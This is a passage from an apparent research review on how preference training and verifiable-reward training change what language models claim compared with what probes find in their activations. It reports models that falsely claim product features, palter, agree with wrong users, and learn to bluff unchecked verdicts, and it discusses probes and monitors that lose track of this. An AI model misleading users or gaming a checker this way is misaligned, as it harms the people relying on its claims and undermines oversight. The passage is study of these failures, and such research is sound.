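Here $\pi$ is the probability of an answer, $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Truth can enter this formula only through the rater's score.

Suppose the possible answers are "yes, it has the feature" and "no, it doesn't", and raters give "yes" the same bonus $b$ whether or not it is true. The logit margin then becomes

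$$\log\frac{\pi(\text{yes})}{\pi(\text{no})} = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{yes})}{\pi_{\text{start}}(\text{no})} + \frac{b}{\beta}$$

Every margin rises by the same amount. If $b/\beta$ is 3, a model that said "yes" 20% of the time now says it 83% of the time. This shifts the criterion $c$ without changing the sensitivity $d'$, so in principle a reward for pleasing answers can change most of a model's assertions without changing anything it represents. In practice, raters check some facts and training doesn't reach this ideal, so experiments are needed to show how closely the description fits.

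### A shopping assistant

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, built a setting with this incentive. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B played shop assistants who could see eight features of each of three products, while the customer could see at most the prices. The customer, played by the larger Llama-3.1-70B, insisted on one feature and chose the more satisfactory of two assistants before learning whether the product had it. The researchers trained the assistants on 10,000 of these choices.

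Satisfaction rose during training, but the benefit to the customer fell. A purchase without the required feature scored −1 and no purchase scored 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. Llama-2-7B's average score ended below zero, so its customers would have done better, on average, to buy nothing. When the simulated customer saw the outcome before judging the assistant, training raised the benefit, so the harm came from raters judging without that information. The raters were simulated, but in each of ten scenarios used as a check, a majority of 30 people preferred the same assistant as the simulated customer.

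Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, then looked at what the trained assistants claimed. They took the cheapest product in each of 1,200 scenarios and made three versions, in which the assistant's information said that the product had the required feature, said that it didn't, or left it out. Another model classified the replies. The table gives the percentage that claimed the feature was present:

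| Assistant's information | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after | Llama-2-7B, before | Llama-2-7B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not specified | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

In one example, a customer wanted a microwave with a quick-start button, but the information about one of the three microwaves didn't mention the button. Before training, the assistant pointed this out. After training, it said that all three had the button and recommended the microwave whose information didn't mention it.

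The formulas for $d'$ and $c$, applied to the "present" and "absent" rows, show that Llama-3-8B's criterion moved from about 0 to −1.2. This is a strong lean towards "yes", as a constant bonus would predict. Its sensitivity also fell, from 2.3 to 1.5. In Llama-2-7B, the criterion moved from 0.1 to −1.1 and sensitivity fell from 1.6 to 1.0. If "present" and "absent" cases were equally common, Llama-3-8B would have gone from 88% correct to 65%. With the best possible criterion, it would still have dropped to 78%. The lean therefore explains a little over half of the drop in accuracy, and the rest is a loss of information in the claims.

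The starting models, which the paper calls base models, already wrote like assistants ("I'd be happy to help you with that"), so the paper is probably comparing chat models before and after more preference training.

### The Bullshit Index

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished bullshit from lying. A liar keeps track of the truth in order to deny it, while a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is. Liang and colleagues turned this into a number:

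$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

For each statement, $p$ is the model's "internal belief", the probability it gives to the statement being true. The model either claims that the statement is true or doesn't, and $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the averages of $p$ for these two groups. The standard deviation of $p$ is $\sigma_p$, and $q$ is the share of statements claimed to be true. $r$ is the ordinary correlation between beliefs and claims. An index of 1 means they are uncorrelated, and 0 means the claims follow the beliefs or consistently reverse them.

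Suppose a model has beliefs of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 about four statements and claims that the first two are true. Then $\mu_1$ is 0.85, $\mu_0$ is 0.15, $\sigma_p$ is 0.354 and $q$ is 0.5, which gives a correlation of 0.99 and an index of 0.01. If training makes the model also claim that the third is true, the correlation drops to 0.65 and the index rises to 0.35.

In the shopping experiment, the index rose by 0.285 after preference training (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355). Liang and colleagues interpret this as growing indifference to truth, but a lower threshold for saying "true" can also raise the index. In the example above, that change alone raised it by 0.34, even though the model still claimed only the statements it gave the highest probabilities. Like accuracy, the index mixes sensitivity with criterion, and it is undefined for a model that claims every statement.

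The researchers measured the model's "internal belief" from its output, whereas a truth probe reads a model's activations. They asked the model whether the product had the feature, offered the answers "1" for yes and "2" for no, and took the probability of the first token. They then compared this direct answer with the model's sales pitch. After training, the model often claimed features in its pitch that it gave a low probability when asked directly. The researchers conclude that the model had become "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it.

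That fits the data, but training may have changed the direct answers too, in which case the activations could contain information that $p$ doesn't measure. The question also has no "not specified" option, so $p$ is hard to interpret where the information was missing. And because the prompt listed the features, the experiment tests whether a model still uses what it has just read, not whether it still represents facts from pretraining. Fitting a probe on the feature list before the training, then testing it afterwards both frozen and refit, would settle whether the internal signal stayed the same.

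Preference training increased paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. It also nearly doubled the harm that paltering did to customers, from 0.49 to 0.89 on the benefit scale. A truth probe would miss this behaviour because the statements are true, a limitation that Berger pointed out for lie detectors in general.

### Inside a model that agrees

Work on sycophancy, or agreeing with users when they are wrong, comes closer to a test on activations. In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) studied twelve open-weight models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Pandey compared activations on prompts where a user held a wrong opinion about a trivia question with activations on prompts where the opinion was right, then did the same for false and true statements with no user involved. Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much they contributed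 to each difference.

In the median model, 67% of the top heads for one comparison were also top heads for the other, although the two comparisons covered different facts. Turning off the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its agreement with wrong users from 28% to 81%, while its accuracy on plain statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads apparently help keep the model from agreeing with a user's error but are not needed to judge a statement on its own. The same test is not very informative for Qwen3-8B, because its accuracy was 50% both before and after, the rate expected from guessing if half the statements were true.

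To test how preference training affects this signal, Pandey used DPO to train two chat models against sycophancy, with 1,000 pairs of answers. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B-Instruct and by almost half in Gemma-2-2B. The relation between the two signals hardly changed, since probes trained on the sycophancy prompts still worked about as well on plain true and false statements, with AUROC changing by less than 0.026.

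Existing models show the same pattern. Meta built Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.3-70B from the same base weights with different post-training. Sycophancy fell from 39% in the first to 3.5% in the second, but the number of shared heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51. Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B trained with DPO, was 3.6 times as sycophantic as Mistral, but the correlation between the two rankings of heads was almost the same (0.848 in Zephyr and 0.846 in Mistral). The overlap also exists in the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, so post-training did not create it.

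Pandey concludes that models register the user's error and agree anyway. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that the signal survives training, because the directions are averages over all prompts with a wrong opinion, including those where the model corrected the user. A model that registered only the errors it corrects could produce the same averages. Ruling this out would require scoring the activations separately on the prompts where the model agreed with the user.

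In a layer-by-layer study, *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put sentences like "I believe the right answer is B" before multiple-choice questions, always with a wrong letter. Seven models with about 7 billion parameters each chose the user's letter 63.7% of the time on average, and the lowest rate was 46.6%. Three of the seven (OPT, Falcon and Pythia) appear to be base models, so a model doesn't need preference training to follow a user's opinion, and may simply be repeating a letter it has just read.

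Wang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final unembedding step to activations at earlier layers to see which answer the model favours at each layer. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct saw only the question, it developed a preference for the correct answer from about layer 16. When it also saw the user's opinion, it formed no strong preference for the correct answer, and the user's answer dominated from about layer 19. The correct answer therefore seems never to have developed, rather than to have been overridden as the paper's title suggests.

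Both studies may be right about what they measured. The logit lens detects only information that already lies along word-producing directions, and the Claude study showed how small a part of the activation that can be. A signal that the user is wrong could exist in the rest of the activation, where a probe can find it but the lens can't. Wang and colleagues also copied activations between prompts with and without the opinion, which changed the answers in both directions. But in Llama they did this at the last layer, 32, where copying the activation comes close to copying the answer.

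### Sycophancy in base and chat models

Ying and colleagues, whose truth probes barely detected sycophantic lying in a chat model, also tested base models. Probes trained on other kinds of truth detected these lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. The probes' directions were also less similar in the chat models.

They conclude that post-training moved sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest that this may explain why chat models are more sycophantic. The 70B chat model still contained the information, since a probe trained on sycophancy itself scored above 0.95. But there are simpler explanations for the drop.

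The drop may depend partly on how the probes were fitted. In two Qwen models, it appeared only with much stronger regularisation, which keeps a probe's weights small. If the representation had moved a long way, the choice of regularisation should matter less.

The replies could also make the probe scores differ without any change in how the model represents truth. If the base model read replies that a chat model had written, a wrong answer was a false statement in someone else's text, and a probe for false statements should do fairly well on it. If the base model wrote its own replies, the two versions gave in on different questions, so the probes were tested on different examples.

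In some of the "lies", the model may also no longer represent the user's answer as false, so a truth probe would have nothing to detect. The 70B chat model switched to the user's answer in only 8.5% of cases, and more often when its original answer was wrong or uncertain. The user was always an expert, such as a physics professor at Stanford, whose answer the model might accept on a hard question. This can't be the whole explanation, because Ying and colleagues got similar results when they kept only cases where the original answer was correct, and Wang and colleagues found that claims of expertise changed the rate of agreement by at most 4.4 points.

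The position of the probe also matters. Pandey took activations at the end of the prompt, before the model replied. Probes trained on sycophancy transferred to plain statements with an AUROC of 0.83–0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Ying and colleagues instead averaged activations over the reply. A model might represent that the user is wrong when it reads the question, but not represent its own agreement as false while writing it.

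The geometry of sycophancy representations also differs between model families. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions in two chat models. In Gemma-3-12B, a probe trained on one kind scored 0.87–0.91 on the other, and the steering directions for the two kinds had a cosine similarity of 0.84. In Llama-3.1-8B, the probes scored only 0.61–0.70, and the similarity was −0.11. So even if post-training did rearrange representations in Llama models, that result may not hold for other models.

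The drop from 0.74 to about 0.6 is good evidence that a truth probe built on ordinary facts becomes less useful for detecting sycophancy in a chat model, but weak evidence that training moved the representation. A fairer comparison would test frozen and refit probes on both checkpoints, using the same replies in the same format.

### Confidence before and after

A model is well calibrated if its answers with a probability of 70% are right 70% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups with similar probabilities and averages the mismatch:

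$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ answers fall into group $b$. If a model gives all its answers a probability of 95% and gets 70% of them right, its ECE is 0.25.

OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave the best-known early example of a model that was well calibrated before post-training and much worse after it. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found the same problem across different models and methods of preference training. A larger share of the miscalibration may come from instruction tuning more broadly. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average but raised expected calibration error by 13.1 points. Using the chat format added another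 2.7 points of error. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards also makes models more overconfident, according to *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026).

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when the prompt presents it as their own than when it presents the same answer as the user's. It also notes that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so guessing can raise a model's score even when no human rates the answers.

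A model can be poorly calibrated without having lost information. Doubling every logit margin makes a model more confident in all its answers but leaves their ranking by confidence unchanged, so the AUROC stays the same while the ECE can get much worse. Laubrock's finding that margins are spread much more widely in post-trained models fits this pattern.

It is less clear whether a probe stays calibrated when the model's output does not. Refitting the probe hardly tests this, because fitting it to correct labels also sets its probabilities. A proper test would apply a base-model probe unchanged to the chat model and compare its probabilities with the share of correct cases. The closest evidence comes from Du and colleagues, whose base-model probes worked almost as well on the Instruct model as probes trained on that model. Accuracy depends on the cut-off, so the cut-off must have stayed roughly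 in place, but a probe can classify accurately and still be far too confident.

Even perfect calibration would not make a model's wording honest. In *The Polite Liar*, DeVilling (2025) gives the example of a model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right. The model is perfectly calibrated, but it phrases each answer as "The answer is X", so the reader never sees the 70%. DeVilling argues that raters encourage this because they mark down answers that admit uncertainty. Although this is a philosophical argument rather than a measurement, DeVilling identifies a step that neither probes nor calibration scores measure, in which the model turns a probability into words.

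### Which stage lowers truthfulness

Few studies measure the training stages separately, so it is hard to tell how much of this comes from preference training. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured them separately in three Pythia base models and Llama-7B, all now long out of date. They first fine-tuned each model on answers that raters had preferred. They then trained one copy of each fine-tuned model with DPO and another with PPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses a separate reward model.

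Accuracy on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA fell by 25% on average over the whole training process, and supervised fine-tuning accounted for most of the decline. The models also went from agreeing with less than 40% of stereotyped statements to agreeing with more than 80%, again mainly because of supervised fine-tuning. The researchers suggest that the models had learned to agree with whatever the user said.

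Raters' preferences may still have contributed to this result, because the fine-tuning data consisted of the answers that raters liked best. The model could have learned to please by imitating those answers, before any reward was involved. This is easy to miss because "supervised fine-tuning" can mean training on raters' favourite answers in one study and on checked answers in another. The TruthfulQA score depends on which option the model ranks first, so it can't show whether the models lost information about the misconceptions or became more likely to choose them.

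The shopping experiment shows that a preference stage can do a lot of damage by itself when raters can't check the claims. Pandey's experiment shows that a preference stage can also remove most of a model's sycophancy when the preferred answers correct the user. In Laubrock's models, whose preference data targeted neither outcome, the preference stages mostly added little to the changes from fine-tuning.

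## Verifiable rewards and claims the checker cannot test

Replacing the rater with a program removes the model's incentive to please the rater, but a program can reward only what it can test. When a model looks for bugs in code, a test can confirm an input that makes the code fail, but it cannot confirm that the code is correct. A model rewarded for answering "correct" when the tests find no bug is therefore also rewarded when the tests miss one.

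In November 2026, Bottman and Oblomkov worked out when such a reward teaches a model to give false verdicts, and used a probe to check whether the model still represents the true ones.

### A verdict that always pays

In their code task, the model saw a short Python function and had to answer CORRECT, or BUGGY with a counterexample. Half of the functions were reference solutions, and the other half had one small change that introduced a bug. For example, one function should compute a term of an arithmetic progression as $a + (n-1)d$, but the buggy version used $n-2$. With $a = 1$, $n = 5$ and $d = 2$, the original returns 9 and the buggy version returns 7, so this input is a valid counterexample. The reward never checked whether an answer of CORRECT was right, so each buggy function represented one whose bug the tests would miss.

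Most of the experiments used Datalog, a simple logic language. In each problem, the model is given facts and rules, such as "p3 follows from p1 and p2", and must decide whether a goal follows from them. It answers DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A checker can verify both kinds of evidence exactly, but Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded DERIVABLE even without a valid proof, so that it could stand in for CORRECT.

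The unchecked verdict always earns $b$, while BUGGY or UNDERIVABLE earns $r$ if the checker accepts the evidence and nothing otherwise. On a buggy function or an underivable problem, the unchecked verdict is false but still earns $b$, so the study calls it a bluff. The true verdict earns $r$ only when the model's evidence is valid, which happens with probability $p$. The study defines "honesty" as the share of these items on which the model gives the true verdict. The models write the verdict and then the evidence, without a chain of thought before either.

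### When a bluff pays more

The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and makes the ones that earn more than the group's average more likely. An answer's advantage is the amount by which it beats that average. If $k$ of the $n$ answers are bluffs, the expected advantages are

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr), \qquad A_{\text{true}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

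Every mixed group therefore favours whichever verdict earns more on average, and honesty should survive when $pr/b$ is greater than 1.

The main Datalog model was a fine-tuned version of the chat model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. On problems whose proofs are two levels deep, it had a $p$ of 0.77 before reinforcement learning. With $b$ fixed at 0.6, two values of $r$ gave opposite results:

| | $r = 0.466$ | $r = 0.97$ |
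|---|---|---|
| Average reward for the true verdict, $pr$ | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| Reward for a bluff, $b$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| $pr/b$ | 0.60 | 1.25 |
| Advantage of a bluff, with 2 bluffs among 8 answers | +0.18 | −0.11 |
| Advantage of the true verdict in the same group | −0.06 | +0.04 |
| Honesty after 100 training steps | 0% | 96% and 98% (two runs) |

The model started at 99% honesty, and its evidence was valid about three times in four. At the lower reward, it still stopped giving the true verdict within 40 steps.

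Rewarding the Datalog models only when they gave valid evidence for their verdict, whichever verdict it was, kept them 90–99.5% honest. This reward can't be used for code because no test can certify a verdict of CORRECT.

### The pull of the correct programs

The simple rule ignores half of the training data. CORRECT is the right answer for correct programs, so training on them makes the model more likely to say CORRECT, and this carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov derive a corrected condition for whether a training step raises honesty:

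$$W_t\,(\tilde p\, r - b) > s\, W_o\, c$$

The left side is the push towards BUGGY from the buggy programs, and the right side is the push towards CORRECT from the correct ones.

$W_t$ and $W_o$ measure how undecided the model still is on buggy and correct programs, respectively. A program adds 1/4 if the model gives each verdict half the time, and 0 if it always gives the same verdict. $\tilde p$ is the success rate averaged with these weights. On correct programs, the right verdict earns $c$ more than the wrong one. The coupling $s$ measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on buggy programs, relative to an update on another buggy program. If $s$ is 1, training moves the verdict on all programs together.

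For Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the coupling was 0.89, the two weights were about equal and $c$ equals $b$, so honesty should rise from the start only when $\tilde p\, r$ is more than about 1.9 times $b$, or, in terms of the ordinary $p$, when $pr/b$ is above about 2.1. But $W_o$ shrinks as the model settles on the correct programs, so when $pr/b$ is between 1 and 2.1, honesty should fall and then recover. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy fell from 66% to 0% by step 30 and was back at 39% by step 100. When the researchers removed the correct programs from training, that share rose to 92% within 10 steps, but by step 30 the model was also calling every correct program buggy.

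A high share of BUGGY verdicts on buggy programs is therefore not the same as good judgment. Sensitivity and criterion separate the two. The table applies them to the coder's results after 100 steps, assuming that it called every program either correct or buggy. A positive criterion means a lean towards CORRECT:

| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | Buggy programs called buggy | Correct programs called buggy | $d'$ | $c$ (criterion) |
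|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 66% | 20% | 1.25 | 0.21 |
| $pr/b = 1.25$ | 39% | 3% | 1.60 | 1.08 |
| $pr/b = 2$ | 74% | 21% | 1.45 | 0.08 |
| $pr/b = 3$ | 93% | 55% | 1.35 | −0.80 |

The payoffs shifted the criterion a lot but changed sensitivity ($d'$) only slightly. Each row comes from one run with 337 programs of each kind, so the small differences in $d'$ may be due to chance.

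### Seven conditions

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the simple rule in seven conditions. They counted a run as surviving if honesty ended at 60% or higher, and as collapsed if it ended at 20% or lower. "Sharpened" models were first trained with the reward given only for valid evidence, which raised $p$.

| Task and starting model | $p$ | Nearest $pr/b$ where all runs collapsed | Nearest $pr/b$ where all runs survived |
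|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School maths with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

In the last condition, a correct answer earned 1, "I don't know" earned 0 and a wrong answer earned $-\lambda$. Adding $\lambda$ to each reward gives the same form as before, with $b = \lambda$ and $r = 1 + \lambda$. The safe choice is now "I don't know", so a collapsed model declines questions it could answer. With the largest penalty, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct declined at least 99% of the problems, including every one it had previously solved in all eight attempts.

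No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Two conditions with ratios slightly below 1 also survived, apparently because the models improved during training. To test this in Datalog, the researchers replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded the true verdict with probability $p$, whether or not the evidence was valid. At a ratio of 0.95, all four runs with the checker fell to 6–48% honesty and then recovered to 68–85%. Their $p$ had risen to 0.86–0.87, which brought the ratio above 1. All four lottery runs collapsed, although they started with the same average reward.

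The rule did well given that it has no fitted constants, but most of the limits in the table rest on one or two runs, and no model had more than 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers also left out the step in standard GRPO that divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. They calculate that including it would move the threshold for the main Datalog model to about $r = b$, or a ratio of 0.77, but they did not test this.

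### A frozen probe in ten collapsed models

Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe on the model before reinforcement learning to tell derivable problems from underivable ones. The probe used layer 27 activations at the last token of the prompt and classified 99% of held-out problems correctly. They then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models trained from the same checkpoint, four with the checker and six with the lottery. These models answered DERIVABLE on about 99% or more of the underivable problems.

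| Probe on the ten collapsed models | Result |
|---|---|
| Frozen probe, AUROC | 0.92–0.99 |
| Frozen probe, underivable problems called derivable at the original cut-off | 55–98% |
| Frozen probe, accuracy at the original cut-off | 51–73% |
| Refit probe, accuracy | 97.5–98.8% |

The probe's original cut-off is zero, and positive scores mean "derivable". In the collapsed models, underivable problems had moved across the cut-off, averaging between +2 and +13, but they still scored below derivable problems, which averaged between +22 and +27. In models that stayed honest, underivable problems averaged between −9 and −18.

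The researchers conclude that the models still represent the truth but have stopped reporting it. The refit probes support this, since they recover nearly all of the original distinction. The frozen probe two layers earlier also supports it, with an AUROC of at least 0.99. Even at its original cut-off, the layer-27 probe classified 2–45% of the underivable problems as underivable, while the models almost never did.

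But the direction may represent the verdict the model is about to give rather than the truth. The starting model was nearly always right, so a probe trained on the truth would also have learned to predict its answers. The probe also took its input from the last position before the verdict. After training, the probe's scores moved towards "derivable" along with the answers, whereas they should have stayed where they were if training had changed only how the model turns a stored truth value into an answer. If so, the model now leans towards DERIVABLE on every problem, but less strongly on the underivable ones. It would then resemble the small Qwen3 model that answered YES 1,200 times while its logit margin still ranked the arguments well.

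The results rule out a simple loss of knowledge, because the collapsed models still contain the information they need to give the right verdict. But the results don't establish that a model represents a problem as underivable when it answers DERIVABLE, which is what the word "bluff" implies. Comparing how the logit margin and the probe rank the problems would show whether the collapse is a shifted criterion or a misaligned readout. It would also be useful to train the probe on problems that the starting model got wrong, because truth and answer differ there.

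The frozen probe's AUROC of 0.92 corresponds to a $d'$ of about 2, so even the best cut-off would give only about 84% accuracy. The refit probe reached 97.5% on the same model, so part of the distinction must have moved to other directions.

### Directions that rotate

Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, measured such movement by comparing Qwen3-0.6B with a publicly available version trained with GRPO on school maths problems. Probes trained separately on each version distinguished 200 maths problems from 200 factual questions with an AUROC of 1.00, so they detected the type of task rather than truth. The difference-of-means directions from the two versions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.45, with a minimum of 0.17 in the middle layers. The trained probes' directions had almost the same average similarity.

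The activations also changed. For the same prompt, the cosine similarity between the two versions' activations was 0.99 in the first layer and 0.49 in the last. This suggests a broad change in the activations, not just a difference in the directions the probes learned.

The size of the rotation is uncertain. Even within one model, the directions found by the two methods had a cosine similarity of only about 0.73 in one middle layer, although both classified almost perfectly. Many directions can separate two groups that are this far apart. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompts reached 0.99, so the task was easy without any representation of reasoning. Nabi did not train the GRPO version, so the two models' training may have differed in other ways.

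A frozen probe could still work with a cosine of 0.45 between the old and new directions. Suppose two groups lie 8 standard deviations apart along the new direction and scatter equally in all directions. Along the old direction, they would still be 3.6 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of 0.99. Nabi did not apply the old probe to the new activations, so the rotation's practical effect is unknown. The Datalog experiment included this test, and its frozen probe kept most of its ranking accuracy, but its original cut-off no longer worked.

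Someone using a frozen probe to monitor a model during this kind of training could therefore mistake shifted scores or a rotated direction for lost knowledge. Refitting the probe would show whether the knowledge was still there, but it needs new labels, which may be missing for the claims the checker cannot test. A narrow probe may also be safer than a general one. Bottman and Oblomkov cite work by Taufeeque and colleagues on models that had learned to cheat on coding tests. In that work, probes refit for the task itself still separated cheating code from honest code, while probes refit for deception in general did much worse.

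### Confidence that earns nothing

A checker that marks only the final answer gives the same reward to a lucky guess as to a justified answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) examined how this affects stated confidence. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on questions that require combining several paragraphs, and removed some of the necessary paragraphs to make many of the questions uncertain. They then asked the model for an answer and a confidence level.

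A second version also earned a reward for its confidence. If the model states confidence $q$, its reward is

$$R = \text{correct} - (q - \text{correct})^2$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the average reward works out as

$$E[R] = p^2 - (q - p)^2$$

The average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the chance that the answer is right. The reward is then $p^2$, so the model earns the most by giving the answer most likely to be right. Some other confidence scores can reward a worse answer because the model is more certain whether it is right. With a logarithmic score, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

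| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC of stated confidence | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Correctness and confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

With the ordinary reward, the calibration error almost exactly equals the share of wrong answers (37%), as it would if the model gave every answer with 100% confidence. Calibration error on the training task fell because the model was right more often, even though its confidence had become useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the other datasets, accuracy hardly changed and calibration error rose. This qualifies the general claim that verifiable rewards worsen calibration, because the result depends on whether accuracy improves.

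The model trained only for correctness still had some information about its mistakes. The average probability of the words in its answer predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of 0.72, although its stated confidence was at chance. A linear probe on the last layer reached only 0.55, so on this task the output probabilities contained information that the probe did not recover. On maths problems the probe did better, with an AUROC of 0.65 compared with 0.52 for the answer's probability.

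Damani and colleagues thus show that a reward can make a model's stated confidence more useful. It is less clear whether training gave the model a new signal or taught it to report an existing one. Only the second version was prompted to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence. Without that analysis, its calibration error was still only 0.09, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

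Even a reward that scores probabilities correctly can produce overconfidence if the training method distorts it. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, traced one such distortion to dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the step that Bottman and Oblomkov left out. Suppose an event has a 70% chance, and a group contains two predictions, 70% and 90%. With a logarithmic reward, the 90% prediction earns 0.25 more than the 70% prediction if the event happens and 1.10 less if it doesn't. On average it earns 0.15 less, so training should favour 70%. But after the division, the higher-scoring prediction in a group of two always gets an advantage of +1 and the lower-scoring one −1. The 90% prediction scores higher in 70% of cases, so its average advantage is +0.4, and training favours it.

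Bereket and Leskovec trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would have a strong effect on cells. Standard GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group, gave a calibration error of 0.29. Without the division, the error was 0.04. Accuracy was almost the same (67% with the division and 68% without), and AUROC was slightly lower with it (0.69 against 0.72). In a simulation with known probabilities, standard GRPO pushed every prediction to 1% or 99%. Two other reinforcement learning methods stayed well calibrated on both tasks. This kind of overconfidence therefore comes from a detail of the algorithm and needn't reflect a change in what the model represents about the outcome.

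### Paying for "I don't know"

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected reward of $2p - 1$, so the model should answer when $p$ is above 50%. If the reward for abstaining is $a$ instead of 0, this threshold becomes $(1 + a)/2$. An ordinary reward that treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer sets $a$ to −1, so a guess never scores lower than abstaining.

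The chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answering factual questions with the help of retrieved documents, changed roughly as this calculation predicts:

| Reward for "I don't know" | Break-even $p$ | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| −1 (same as wrong) | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
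| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward for declining from −1 to 0 cut wrong answers by about 20 percentage points and correct ones by only 4. If the two versions would otherwise have answered alike, the one trained with the higher reward declined about half of the questions it would have got wrong and 6% of those it would have got right. That is a $d'$ of about 1.6, so the model was declining selectively. Wei and colleagues also tried using 256 attempts at each question to label in advance the ones the model could not answer, then rewarding it for declining those. This slightly lowered the average score, perhaps because the labels became outdated as the model learned.

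A rule based on the average $p$ also stops working when a model abstains selectively. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without retrieved documents was right on only 39% of the test questions it tried to answer. In Bottman and Oblomkov's terms, $b$ is 1 and $r$ is 2, so the ratio is 0.78 and the rule would predict a collapse into "I don't know". After training, the model declined 66% of the questions but was right on 74% of those it answered. Wei and colleagues used standard GRPO, which moves the threshold, so this is not a clean test. But a model that can tell its easy questions from its hard ones doesn't have to switch to "I don't know" on all of them together.

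## Reasoning models and the gap along the chain of thought

A reasoning model produces a chain of thought, which can run to thousands of tokens, and then a final answer. Either can differ from what a probe finds in the activations. As in a chat model, the final answer can be wrong even when a probe finds the right one in the activations. The model can also still be comparing options in its chain of thought when a probe can already predict its choice, or the chain can leave out something that changed the answer.

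The chain of thought also adds information, because each token the model writes becomes input for the next. Late positions can therefore contain results the model had not computed when it read the question. Laubrock's OLMo 3 Think comparison and Bottman and Oblomkov's bluffing experiment both collected verdicts without a chain of thought, so neither shows what happens along one.

### When the answer becomes readable

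Boppana and colleagues tracked the final answer through the chains of two large open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and GPT-OSS 120B. They used multiple-choice questions with four options, from a re-checked version of the MMLU exam and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They cut each chain off at many points and predicted the final answer from the part before the cut in three ways:

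- **Attention probe.** This classifier learns which tokens matter most, takes a weighted average of their activations and predicts one of the four letters. On R1's MMLU chains it was right 88% of the time, averaged over all positions. A linear probe on single tokens reached 32%, and an attention probe trained on random labels reached 28%.
- **Forced answer.** They ended the chain at the cut and made the model choose a letter immediately.
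- **Monitor.** Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text and named the answer the chain was heading for, or replied "N/A" if the text gave no clear sign.

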